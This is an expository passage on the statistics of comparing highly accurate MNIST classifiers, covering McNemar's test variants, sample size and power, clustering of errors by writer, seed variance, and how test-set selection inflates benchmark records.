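*TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of statistics for medical AI, also reports that researchers often prefer mid-p for small samples. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) instead uses the exact test for fewer than 25 discordant cases and a chi-square test with a continuity correction for 25 or more. The correction subtracts 1 from the gap before squaring it.

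On MNIST the choice can decide the outcome.

| Split | Exact | Mid-p | Normal | Normal, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 5 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 6 to 0 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.041 |
| 5 to 0 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.074 |
| 4 to 0 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.046 | 0.134 |

Splits of 5 to 0 and 4 to 0 are significant under some versions of the test but not others. Anyone who picks the version after seeing the counts can get the answer they want, so it is sensible to name the test beforehand and publish $b$ and $c$, from which readers can compute the other results. The exact test is the safer default for claiming superiority because its false alarm rate never exceeds 5%, whatever the number of discordant images. Mid-p, by contrast, would declare a difference in 6.25% of pairs of equally good models with exactly five discordant images.

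The last row bears on Yadav and Bottou's claim that four additional misclassifications out of 10,000 are enough to call one classifier worse with 95% confidence. Their criterion, $b - c \ge 1.7\sqrt{b+c}$, is a one-sided test, which counts only splits in the direction the researcher predicted. With a split of 4 to 0, the threshold is 3.4, so the gap of four passes. With 5 to 1, the threshold rises to about 4.2, and the same gap fails. The claim therefore holds only if the better model makes no errors that the worse one avoids. It also depends on the normal approximation, which is least accurate for counts as small as four. The exact one-sided p-value for a 4 to 0 split is 1/16, or 0.063, and the two-sided value is twice that. Under the exact test, even a researcher who had named the expected winner in advance would need at least a 5 to 0 split.

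A p-value of 0.30 means that the data are compatible with A and B being equally good, but it doesn't show that they are. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods partly because these give the probability that one model is better. A simple version uses only the discordant images, which one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If A's share of these errors is equally likely beforehand to take any value, a split of 10 errors by A to 5 by B gives an 89% probability that B has the lower error rate. However, two models near the ceiling are more likely to be almost equal than to differ greatly, and a prior that reflected this would move the probability towards 50%. Still, someone who has to choose between them may as well pick B if both cost the same to run. Significance matters for the claim that B's method is an improvement, because other people may build on it.

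### Keysers's four systems

Keysers made the most detailed published analysis of this kind on MNIST, using the four systems whose errors he compared in 2006. They were Simard's neural network, with 42 errors; the image distortion model, which finds the most similar training images after letting each pixel shift slightly, with 54; a support vector machine, with 56; and a method that matches digits by the shape of their outlines, with 63.

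He used a paired bootstrap. A computer draws 10,000 images at random from the test set, putting each back before the next draw, so some images appear several times and others not at all. It then counts both systems' errors on this resampled set and records which made fewer. A system's "probability of improvement" is the share of resampled sets on which it does better, over many repetitions. Because both systems are tested on the same images each time, the method accounts for errors they share.

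Keysers also printed the index number of every image that each system misread, which allows McNemar's test on the same data. The last column gives the results.

| Comparison | Errors | Misread by only one | Probability of improvement | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network and shape matching | 42, 63 | 22, 43 | 99% | 0.013 |
| Network and support vector machine | 42, 56 | 22, 36 | 96% | 0.09 |
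| Network and image distortion model | 42, 54 | 25, 37 | 92% | 0.16 |
| Vote of all four and network | 35, 42 | 6, 13 | 94% | 0.17 |

The two columns are closer than they look, because a probability of improvement is roughly 100% minus a one-sided p-value. A probability of 92% therefore corresponds to a p-value of 0.08 one-sided and 0.16 two-sided. Keysers called the 96% result significant but not the 92% result. By a two-sided test, only the first row is significant. The 94% for the vote of four convinced him that the improvement was real, but the vote got only 13 images right that the network alone misread, and it misread six that the network got right.

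With fewer errors, the bootstrap overstates the evidence for the better model because it can only resample images already in the test set. Suppose the better model correctly classifies five images that the other gets wrong, and the reverse never happens. The better model then wins in every resample that includes at least one of those five images. This gives a 99.3% probability of improvement, while the exact one-sided p-value is 0.031. McNemar's exact test is therefore the better tool for models with near-perfect accuracy.

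Before this analysis, researchers could use a simpler rule, under which differences of more than 0.1 percentage points, or ten images, may count as significant. Keysers attributes the rule to the 1998 paper by LeCun and co-authors. His results show that it was too lenient for systems of 2006, since gaps of 12 and 14 images both fail the two-sided test. It was even more lenient in 1998, when ten images was one standard error of a single score at the typical error rate of 1%. *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?* (Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues, 1998) set a much stricter standard. With 10,000 independent characters and an error rate of about 1%, it guaranteed significance only for a difference of 0.3 times the error rate, or 30 images. For today's best models, ten images is a large gap. It passes the exact test whenever no more than 20 images are discordant, and two models with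 nine and 19 errors can have at most 28. Because the number of discordant images changes from pair to pair, no fixed number of points can serve as the threshold.

### How many images the comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. Suppose the true error rates of A and B are 0.25% and 0.20%, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of a significant result. Miller gives a formula for the required number of items, which for classifiers that always give the same answer to the same image reduces to

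$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the true gap, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and $V$ is the variance of the difference on one image. If the analysis ignores pairing, $V$ is the sum of the two models' variances:

$$V = 0.0025\times0.9975+0.0020\times0.9980=0.00449$$

With $\delta = 0.0005$, the formula gives a required sample of about 141,000 images for each model. In a paired analysis, $V$ is the share of discordant images minus $\delta^2$. If 0.15% of images are discordant, as in the split of 10 to 5, $V$ is 0.00150 and the requirement falls to about 47,000 images. If the errors were fully nested, only 0.05% of images would be discordant and the requirement would fall to about 15,700, which is still more than the 10,000 images in the standard test set.

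In Miller's example, 969 questions are enough to detect a gap of three percentage points between language models. The MNIST gap is 60 times smaller, which by itself would multiply the number of test items needed by 3,600. But the number grows only about fiftyfold, because near-perfect models give the same result on almost every image, so the difference between them varies much less from image to image.

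With 10,000 images and 0.15% discordant, the same formula gives a power of about 25%, so the test would miss B's real advantage about three times out of four. A significant result would usually overstate that advantage, because with 15 discordant images the split must be at least 12 to 3 to be significant, a gap of nine errors when the true gap is five. The 60,000 test images that Yadav and Bottou reconstructed are enough for the paired comparison but not for the unpaired one.

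It is best to decide on the smallest gap that matters before looking at any results. *Maya a1* (2026), which describes a model for choosing between fixed options, does this by requiring both a p-value below 0.01 and a difference of at least five percentage points. Five points is far too large a threshold for MNIST, but a bank that reads a million digits a day could work out what a gap of 0.05 points would cost it. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, calculates how many test items are needed to detect a given gap, and its simulation mode accounts for two models' tendency to fail on the same items.

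### Digits by the same writer

All of these calculations assume that the images are independent, but MNIST's are not. Each of NIST's writers filled in a form with 130 digits, 13 of each kind, according to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*. Someone whose 4 looks like a 9 will probably write several like it, and a model that misreads one is likely to misread the others. Three such errors are weaker evidence about a model than three errors on digits by different people.

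Survey statisticians measure the loss by the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average:

$$D = 1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of images per writer, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on two images by the same writer. The standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{D}$. Nobody seems to have published a value of $\rho$ for MNIST, but if it were 0.05, for illustration, the design effect would be 1.95 for the students, who wrote about 20 test images each, and 6.15 for the Census employees, who wrote about 104 each.

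In other tests the effect can be large. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, gave a small language model sets of 100 maths problems. When the problems came from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of its score across sets was 2.7 percentage points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The 95% confidence intervals that ignored the templates kept the same width, and contained the true score only 51% of the time. Miller found that allowing for groups tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions share a passage.

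Keysers's lists suggest that errors on MNIST also cluster by writer. Of the neural network's 42 errors, 18 are in the Census half of the test set. If these were spread at random, they would be nearly 280 images apart on average, but four of them are images 6572, 6577, 6598 and 6626, and another four lie between 9680 and 9730. This half is ordered by writer, so one or two people may well have written the digits in each cluster.

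To allow for writers in a paired comparison, one first finds the net difference $D_w$ for every writer $w$, the number of that person's digits that only A misreads minus the number that only B misreads. Miller's formula for grouped, paired data then gives, to a very good approximation when the overall gap is small,

$$SE(b-c)\approx\sqrt{\sum_w D_w^2}$$

If every discordant image comes from a different writer, the sum is $b + c$ and the formula agrees with McNemar's. But if, in the split of 10 to 5, four of A's ten errors are on digits by one person, that person adds 16 to the sum instead of 4, and the standard error rises from 3.9 to 5.2 images.

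The bootstrap also works with whole writers. Yadav and Bottou traced every test image to its writer, so the information is available, and the procedure is short:

1. Group the test images by writer, keeping students and Census employees apart.
2. Draw 250 students and 48 employees at random, with replacement, and take all the images of each person drawn, twice if the person comes up twice.
3. Calculate the difference between the two models' error rates on these images.
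4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences as the interval.

*Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* uses the same method with 4,000 repetitions and 304 queries instead of writers. The first two steps keep students and employees apart because of a warning from Qiu. On a set of maths problems grouped by subject and difficulty, the design-effect formula predicted the extra variance well, but that variance came from the changing mix of subjects and levels and disappeared when the mix was fixed. On MNIST, a correlation calculated over all 298 writers would partly reflect that students write less legibly than Census employees.

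Resampling whole groups is reliable only when there are many groups. In Qiu's experiments, the method's nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, and only 53% of the time when 40 programming tasks came from two code repositories. MNIST has 298 writers, but if only 15 images are discordant, at most 15 writers affect the gap. With so few writers, a more reliable method is to repeatedly toss a coin for the sign of each writer's net difference in errors between the models, and count how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. When every discordant image has a different writer, this is exactly McNemar's test. In the example with four errors on one person's digits, the p-value rises from 0.30 to 0.51.

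To compare more than two models, one can fit a single statistical model to all the results, with separate terms for the models, items and groups. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend this approach, which also estimates each item's difficulty, in the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that for two models the basic version gives the same answer as Miller's paired formula. It also notes that a single term for all groups is only a rough fit if items in some groups are much more alike than items in others, as seems likely for handwriting.

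### Log loss and calibration

Counting errors discards most of what a classifier produces. A network usually gives a probability for each digit, and a model that reads a 7 with a probability of 0.99 has done better than one that gives it 0.55, though both are right. Log loss grades the probability itself:

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

where $p(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the official label $y_i$ of image $x_i$. An image costs 0.01 at a probability of 0.99, 0.60 at 0.55, and 4.6 at 0.01. To compare two models, one takes the difference in cost on every image and divides the average difference by its standard error, with all 10,000 images contributing and not only the discordant ones.

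Miller recommends scoring language models by their probabilities where possible, and in his example this reduces the variance by two thirds compared with grading one answer per question. The reduction comes from removing the randomness in how a language model picks its answer. An MNIST classifier has no such randomness, so any advantage of log loss there comes only from grading predictions more finely than right or wrong.

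When accuracy is close to 100%, wrong labels can outweigh that gain. A model might read every digit correctly, giving its answer a probability of 0.9999 on the 9,985 images with correct labels and giving the official label 0.0001 on the 15 with wrong labels. The correctly labeled images add about 1.0 to the total log loss and the other 15 add 138, so more than 99% of the loss comes from images the model reads correctly. A second model, identical except that it gives those wrong labels a probability of 0.01, has about half the log loss. The comparison therefore has to leave out the disputed labels, or at least be reported with and without them. Even then, a few hard images may contribute most of the total, and the normal approximation fails for the same reason as with a handful of errors.

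Log loss also depends on a model's overall confidence. Dividing all of a network's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities makes the network more or less confident without changing its answers. A fair comparison requires tuning this constant for each model on images used for neither training nor testing.

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the images that a model reads with 90% confidence, it should get about 90% right. The common measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts the images into bins by the model's confidence in its answer and averages the mismatch:

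$$ECE=\sum_{j}\frac{n_j}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_j-\text{confidence}_j\bigr|$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of images in bin $j$, and the other two terms are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. *Maya a1* uses ten equal-width bins and bootstrap intervals. With these bins, a near-perfect MNIST model puts almost every image in the top one, from 0.9 to 1, so the measure reduces to the difference between overall accuracy and average confidence. For a model with 20 errors and an average confidence of 99.9%, that difference is 0.1 percentage points, or ten images, while the accuracy alone has a standard error of 4.5 images. Two good models will seldom differ by more than the noise. A model whose confidence is too high on hard digits and too low on easy ones can still get a perfect score.

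When models are this accurate, the ranking of a model's answers by confidence is more useful than its average confidence, because a person can check the digits the model is least sure of. Suppose the plan, fixed in advance, is to check 100 images per model. If 18 of B's 20 errors are among its 100 least confident answers, but only 12 of A's 25 are among its own, the check leaves B with two errors and A with 13. If the models share none of these remaining errors, McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.007. Before the check, the difference between the models could not have been significant, however much their errors overlapped.

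## Allowing for training luck and for selection on the test set

McNemar's test compares two trained networks. A claim that a new architecture or kind of augmentation improves digit recognition compares two training recipes, and a recipe has no single score because each seed produces a different network. The five networks that Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber trained from one recipe made between 40 and 53 errors, so with a single run they could have published either figure. To compare recipes, we therefore need to know how much scores vary between seeds and how many attempts were made to get the published score.

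### What a lucky seed is worth

The largest study of this variation used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes that, like MNIST, has 10,000 test images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained the same nine-layer convolutional network 60,000 times at each of several training lengths, changing only the seed. The longest runs, at 64 epochs (passes through the training images), had an average accuracy of 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best of these runs beat the worst by 1.4 points.

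Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images to find out whether the lucky networks were really better. If some seeds produce better networks, those that do well on one half should also do well on the other. After 64 epochs, the runs that scored in the top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

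Jordan's explanation is that a recipe's errors on different images are nearly independent. For every test image *i* there is a probability $\varepsilon_i$ that a network from this recipe misreads it, and whether a particular network misreads one image tells us almost nothing about whether it misreads another. One photograph was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. Under independence, 21.97% should get both right, and 21.83% did. If all errors behave like this, the variance of the error rate between runs is

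$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

An image that every network classifies correctly, or that every network misclassifies, adds nothing to the sum. The variation comes from images that only some networks get wrong, and an image that half of them get wrong adds the most. For the 64-epoch runs, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149.

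The small excess over the prediction is informative, because real differences in quality would make errors on different images rise and fall together. Jordan proves that this expression is an unbiased estimate of the variance in the networks' true error rates, those they would have on unlimited new images:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{true}} = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\text{Var}_{\text{observed}} - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

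It gives a true standard deviation of 0.033 points, so about 95% of the variance on the test set came from luck with those particular images. This holds only if training is long enough. After only four epochs, the observed standard deviation was 0.56 points and the true one was 0.52, so most of the difference between those networks was real.

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, instead concluded from similar data that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83% across 10,000 short CIFAR-10 runs, and in 500 longer runs the spread stopped shrinking once training had converged. But independent errors would also produce a stable spread on one test set, and Picard did not check whether the good seeds stayed good on other images. Jordan did check this, so Jordan's reading is better supported for fully trained networks.

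There are exceptions. Jordan found large real differences between seeds when fine-tuning the language model BERT-Large, which sometimes fails outright, and when testing ImageNet networks on images unlike their training data, such as sketches. MNIST has an exception too, in robustness rather than accuracy. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks to about 99.5% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. They then used a program to try to prove, for each image, that no change to its pixels below a certain size could alter the network's answer. At one such size the proof succeeded for 54% of images on average, with a standard deviation between seeds of 28.9 points. Networks that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the next 50, with a correlation of at least 0.966. A seed's advantage in robustness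 can therefore be real even when its advantage in accuracy is luck, so anyone who cares about robustness has to test the individual network.

### The same check on MNIST

Byerly, Kalganova and Dear (2020), in *No Routing Needed Between Capsules*, give the most detailed account of how runs differ on MNIST. Their convolutional network has three branches that each make a prediction. They tried three ways of weighting the branches, with 32 runs of each. The 96 networks agreed on 9,912 of the 10,000 test images, including five that all of them misclassified, so any difference in score between runs came from the other 88 images.

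The average network made about 23 errors, with a standard deviation of 1.8 to 2.5 images, depending on the weighting. Every network misread the same five images, so about 18 of the 23 errors fell among the 88 disputed images. If each of those images had the same chance of being misread, about 20%, independent errors would give a standard deviation of 3.8 images. The chances are surely unequal, which makes the standard deviation lower. The paper prints under each disputed image how many networks read it correctly, so a reader can put the real values into Jordan's formula.

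Jordan also derived formulas that predict the variance of the error rate between runs from just the average error rate and the number of test images, $n$. They assume that a training recipe is calibrated across runs, meaning that of the images that 30% of the networks call a 4, about 30% should really be labelled 4. For a task with two classes and no real differences between runs, the variance is then the average error rate divided by $2n$. For $k$ classes, it is at least the average error rate divided by $nk$. This lower limit is loose on MNIST because most doubtful digits have two plausible readings, not ten. The usual binomial formula overstates the variation because it treats each run as if it had its own random test set, when all runs are tested on the same easy and hard images.

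| Recipe | Runs | Average errors | Observed SD | Lower limit | Two-class formula | Binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cireşan and colleagues | 5 | 47.0 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| An and colleagues, medium grid | 30 | 24.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Byerly and colleagues, equal weights | 32 | 22.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Byerly and colleagues, learned weights | 32 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 4.7 |

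All figures except the number of runs are in images, and the standard deviation for An and colleagues is calculated from their published confidence interval. Every recipe's standard deviation is between the lower limit and the binomial figure. The last three recipes also vary less than the two-class formula predicts. One likely reason is that every network gets the same handful of images wrong, probably because they are mislabelled, which adds to the errors but not to the variation. The other is that both papers recorded each network's best test score during training, and best scores vary less than ordinary ones.

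This evidence does not rule out that lucky MNIST seeds are also better on new digits. Jordan's 0.033 percentage points would be 3.3 images in 10,000, which is negligible next to CIFAR-10's 558 errors but larger than the margin of several MNIST records. Real differences between MNIST networks are probably much smaller, because the networks make so few errors, but nobody seems to have published the split-half test for MNIST. The test would need only a few dozen runs and the digits that Yadav and Bottou recovered.

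### How selection makes a record

If seeds differ mostly by luck, choosing the best-scoring network on the test set buys a better score without a better network. The expected gain depends on the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores and the number $m$ of independent attempts. For scores with a roughly normal distribution, the best of $m$ lies above the average by

$$a_m\,\sigma, \qquad a_{10}=1.5,\quad a_{30}=2.0,\quad a_{100}=2.5,\quad a_{1000}=3.2,\quad a_{10\,000}=3.9$$

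Picard's 10,000 runs had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so the best run should have been about 0.9 points above the average. It was 0.81 points above.

An and colleagues reached the 2020 record of nine errors through several rounds of selection. They trained each network for 150 epochs and kept the checkpoint, a saved copy of the network, that scored best on the test set. They then drew ensembles at random from these checkpoints. To get the record result, they took the ten best-scoring three-network voting ensembles of each type and combined one from each type. Their averages show how much each step contributed.

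| Step | Errors |
|---|---|
| One network, average over epochs 50 to 150 | 30.5 to 32.9 |
| One network, at its best epoch on the test set | 23.3 to 25.5 |
| Vote of three networks, one of each type, drawn at random | 19.9 |
| Two-stage vote of nine networks, drawn at random | 18.8 |
| Two-stage vote made from the best-scoring votes of three | 13.5 |
| The best of these, and the published record | 9 |

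Picking the best epoch removed about seven errors, voting removed about five more, and picking the best ensembles removed almost ten. Voting would have removed more if it had come before the choice of epoch, but selection still accounts for most of the gap between a typical network's 30 errors and the record's nine. A randomly drawn ensemble of this kind makes about 19 errors, two fewer than the five-network vote of 2013, and even that count is lowered by choosing checkpoints on the test set.

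Ordinary luck is enough to explain such results. An and colleagues scored 1,000 random votes, each combining one network of each type. Their confidence interval implies a standard deviation of 2.4 images, so the best of 1,000 independent votes should make about eight fewer errors than average. The best vote made 13 errors, seven fewer than average. A slightly smaller gap is to be expected, because the votes reused the same few dozen networks and so were not independent.

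Byerly and colleagues searched much further, computing the majority vote of every group that could be formed from the 32 networks in each experiment. There are $2^{32}$ such groups, or about 4.3 billion. The accuracy they reported, 99.87% (13 errors), is the highest that any group reached.

| Weighting of the branches | Average errors, one network | Votes with 18 errors or fewer | Votes with 13 errors |
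|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 22.7 | 3.3% | 184 |
| Learned, random start | 23.2 | 16.8% | 0 |
| Learned, equal start | 22.5 | 40.6% | 64 |

The 13 errors in the first row come from one vote out of 23 million. In all three experiments, more than half of the votes made at least 19 errors. The table also shows that choosing a recipe by its best result can mislead, since equal weights produced the most record-setting votes but the fewest good ones. The paper's record for a single network, 17 errors, is likewise the best of 32 runs that averaged 22.5. It is 2.2 standard deviations better than that average, and chance would predict a gap of 2.1 for the best of 32 runs.

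Selection is often less visible than this. Picard points out that a researcher who keeps adjusting a model is also trying new random outcomes, even when the adjustments do nothing, and that referees who prefer high scores select again among thousands of submissions. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) suggests that many researchers tolerate tuning on the test set because they assume that comparing one tuned model with another is still reasonable. On MNIST, that comparison is safe only if both teams made about the same number of attempts. With a standard deviation of 2.4 images, the best of ten attempts gets about four more images right than the average attempt, and the best of 1,000 gets about eight more. Two equally good recipes could therefore end up with nine and 13 errors just because one team made more attempts.

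A significance test does not correct for this selection, because its p-value is valid only if nobody chose the models by their results on the same images. For example, a selected model might make 11 errors and an ordinary one 19, with 1 image missed only by the selected model and 9 missed only by the ordinary one. The exact p-value is then 0.02, even though both models were trained with the same recipe.

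### Comparing recipes without selection

The remedy is to make every choice on images outside the test set:

1. Set aside about 10,000 of the 60,000 training images as a validation set. It is best to set aside whole writers, so that no one's handwriting is in both parts.
2. Use the validation set for all decisions: settings, the epoch at which to stop, and the members of an ensemble.
3. Fix the number of runs for each recipe in advance, and count them all.
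4. Score every finished network once on the test set, and report the average and standard deviation. Picard recommends adding the minimum and maximum.

The networks lose a sixth of their training images, which may add a few errors. Retraining on all 60,000 images once the settings and the number of epochs are final avoids this. An ensemble counts as one run of its own recipe, so a claim about ensembles needs several ensembles, each made from separate networks. In *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024) drew ensembles from 800 small networks trained on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.25 points, or 20 of the 8,000 test images, for ensembles of three networks and 0.10 points for ensembles of 30. They recommend at least 30 networks if an ensemble is to represent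 its recipe.

How many runs a comparison needs follows from the same kind of power calculation as the number of images. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ between two recipes at the 5% level, each needs about

$$r = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. With a standard deviation of two images, that is 63 runs for a difference of one image, 16 for two images and three for five images. The formula is slightly too optimistic for small numbers, since one also has to estimate $\sigma$ from the runs.

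Showing that two recipes are equally good takes a different test. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, criticise the habit of calling two methods "on par" because two or three runs of each showed no significant difference. They ask researchers to name in advance the largest difference that would not matter, and to claim equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. If the recipes are truly equal, an 80% chance of success requires

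$$r \ge \frac{2\,(1.645+1.282)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each, where $\delta$ is now the margin. For a margin of two MNIST images and a standard deviation of two, that is 18 runs. Knopov and Shvai do not trust the formula below five runs, and advise rounding smaller answers up to five.

An earlier study by Knopov compared two training methods with two runs each and failed to show equivalence. Given the variation between those runs, the test would have shown equivalence only about 3% of the time even if the methods had been identical, and it needed 12 runs of each method. That estimate is shaky because it comes from four runs. A pilot of five runs per method is better but still risky. When Knopov and Shvai simulated such pilots with a public collection of 1,000 CIFAR-10 networks, two thirds of the pilots underestimated the number of runs needed, partly because they usually missed the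 rare seeds that train badly. Using the upper end of an 80% confidence bound on the variance corrected most of this.

They also warn against adding the binomial uncertainty to the variation between runs when all runs share a test set. On one language task, this would have raised the recommended number of runs from five to 20. On MNIST, with an observed variance of 4 and a binomial variance of about 23, it would lead to nearly seven times as many runs as needed.

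More runs measure the difference between two recipes on these 10,000 images ever more exactly, but they don't provide new images. One recipe may happen to suit the test digits. To cover both kinds of chance, one can extend the paired comparison from single networks to recipes. For each image, let $d_i$ be the share of recipe A's runs that misread it minus the share of recipe B's. The gap in average errors is the sum of the $d_i$, and if errors on different images are independent, as on CIFAR-10, its standard error is approximately

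$$SE \approx \sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}$$

With one run of each model, every discordant image contributes 1, and the formula is the one behind McNemar's test. Extra runs reduce the standard error by replacing these 1s with small fractions. Suppose that 30 hard images account for the whole difference, and that networks from A misread each of them 60% of the time and networks from B 40%. On average, A makes six more errors than B. With a single run of each, there are about 16 discordant images and the standard error is 4, so a gap of six is not significant. With ten runs of each on the same test images, the standard error falls to about 1.6, and the gap is nearly four times the standard error.

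### Correcting for many comparisons

A researcher who tests 20 useless changes at the 5% level has a 64% chance of getting at least one significant result if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons $K$, so a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below $0.05/K$. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

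MNIST has been used in thousands of comparisons, and Yadav and Bottou used the correction for multiple comparisons to calculate how many can be made before a result is no longer significant. In their example, two classifiers make 200 and 170 errors, and the conclusion that the first is worse holds at 95% confidence with up to 4,545 paired comparisons. They used a one-sided test and the normal approximation. The exact two-sided test still allows about 2,100. Confidence intervals for individual error rates become too wide to separate the classifiers after far fewer experiments. After 50, the corrected interval for the first classifier is 2% plus or minus 0.5 points, which includes the second one's 1.7%.

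Differences between near-perfect models can withstand much less correction for multiple comparisons. A gap of six errors, even with the best possible split of 6 to 0, is significant only as a single comparison. A split of 8 to 0 remains significant after correction for up to six comparisons, 10 to 0 for up to 25, and 12 to 0 for up to 102. Between 2013 and 2020 the record fell from 21 errors to nine, and no single step removed more than four, so none of those steps would be significant on a strict count of comparisons.

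The correction also assumes that researchers listed the comparisons before seeing any results. In practice they use the scores to decide what to try next, which can fit a model to the test set faster than trying a fixed list. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies this theoretically, for a leaderboard that reports the best score so far. With a fixed number of scoring criteria, the test set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, as it would for a fixed list. With more criteria, the required size rises towards the square root of the number of submissions. MNIST has just one criterion, which is reassuring, but its test labels are public, so a researcher can look at every misread digit, not only the score.

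### What happened on 50,000 fresh digits

Nobody knows how many comparisons people have made on the MNIST test set or how they chose them, so we can't work out from theory how much its repeated use has biased results. The bias can be measured directly with the 50,000 test digits that Yadav and Bottou recovered, which come from the same source and had not been used for 25 years. Yadav and Bottou trained a range of models on the ordinary training set and tested them on both the standard and the recovered digits.

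| Model | Standard test set | Recovered digits | Rank on standard set | Rank on recovered digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three convolutional networks | 0.24% | 0.32% | 1 | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% | 2 | 3 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% | 3 | 2 |
| Convolutional network c | 0.46% | 0.56% | 4 | 4 |
| Convolutional network d | 0.58% | 0.69% | 5 | 5 |
| LeNet-5 variant | 0.82% | 1.08% | 6 | 7 |
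| Convolutional network b | 0.86% | 0.97% | 7 | 6 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% | 8 | 8 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% | 9 | 9 |
| Three most similar images | 2.95% | 3.19% | 10 | 10 |

Every model did worse on the recovered digits, by 0.08 to 0.41 points, but 43 of the 45 pairs of models kept their order. The best number of neighbors for the nearest-neighbor classifier and the best settings for the support vector machine were the same on both sets. The best size for the one-layer network changed from 700 units to 1,100, but all sizes from 300 to 1,100 had performed about equally well.

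VGG-11 and ResNet-18, two standard convolutional architectures, changed places, and so did the LeNet-5 variant and network b. Both pairs were four images apart on the standard test set, and all pairs at least five images apart kept their order. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are about equal on the recovered digits too, with roughly 265 and 255 errors, so their order on the standard set was arbitrary. The other reversal is probably real. Network b made about 55 fewer errors than the LeNet-5 variant, a difference that would be significant in a paired test if the two share at least 120 of their roughly 500 errors. Anyone who had picked the LeNet-5 variant for its four-image lead would have picked the worse model. Two pairs are a tiny sample, but the result fits the calculations for single pairs, in which a gap of four errors is never significant under the exact test.

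Yadav and Bottou conclude that "test set rot" exists but is much less severe than people feared, and that repeated use has affected the absolute error rates more than the rankings. They attribute the stability of the rankings to testing all models on the same images. The rankings support their conclusion, but it is less clear that overuse caused the higher error rates, because the recovered digits may be harder. The Census half of the standard test set comes from only 48 unusually neat writers, and most of the recovered Census digits come from other people. The student digits allow a cleaner comparison because the same 250 students wrote them in both sets. If models also do worse on the students' recovered digits, a difference in writers cannot be the reason. Writer labels are public, so this check is easy to run.

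Other heavily used test sets show the same pattern. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that Recht and co-workers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell, but models that were better on the old set were generally better on the new one, even though the newer models had had more time to adapt to the old set. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that in Kaggle contests, public scores predicted the order on hidden data very well, despite thousands of competing teams. One explanation is that the models are similar. A thousand models that make mostly the same errors amount to far fewer than a thousand independent attempts to fit the test set. The 96 networks that agreed on 9,912 MNIST digits are an extreme case of such similarity.

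So the fear of an overused test set seems exaggerated for models that differ by dozens of errors. It is more justified at the top of the MNIST ranking, where there is no such evidence. The best model that Yadav and Bottou tested, an ensemble, made 24 errors on the standard set, and the systems with nine to 13 errors owe much more to selection than it probably did. The record system could be tested directly on the 50,000 recovered digits. The ensemble's error rate was a third higher on them than on the standard set. If the record system reads digits as well as its nine errors suggest, a similar increase would give it about 60 errors on the recovered digits. If it is only a typical ensemble of its kind, which makes about 19 errors on the standard set, it should make about 125.

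## Finding the cause of a difference with controlled ablations

Training many networks with each of two recipes can show which recipe leads to fewer errors, but if the recipes differ in several ways, it doesn't show which difference is responsible. To find the cause, researchers run an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one component and holds the rest fixed. The result can contradict the obvious explanation of a record. For example, the five-network vote that set a record in 2013 with DropConnect did equally well without it.

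### Setting up the experiment

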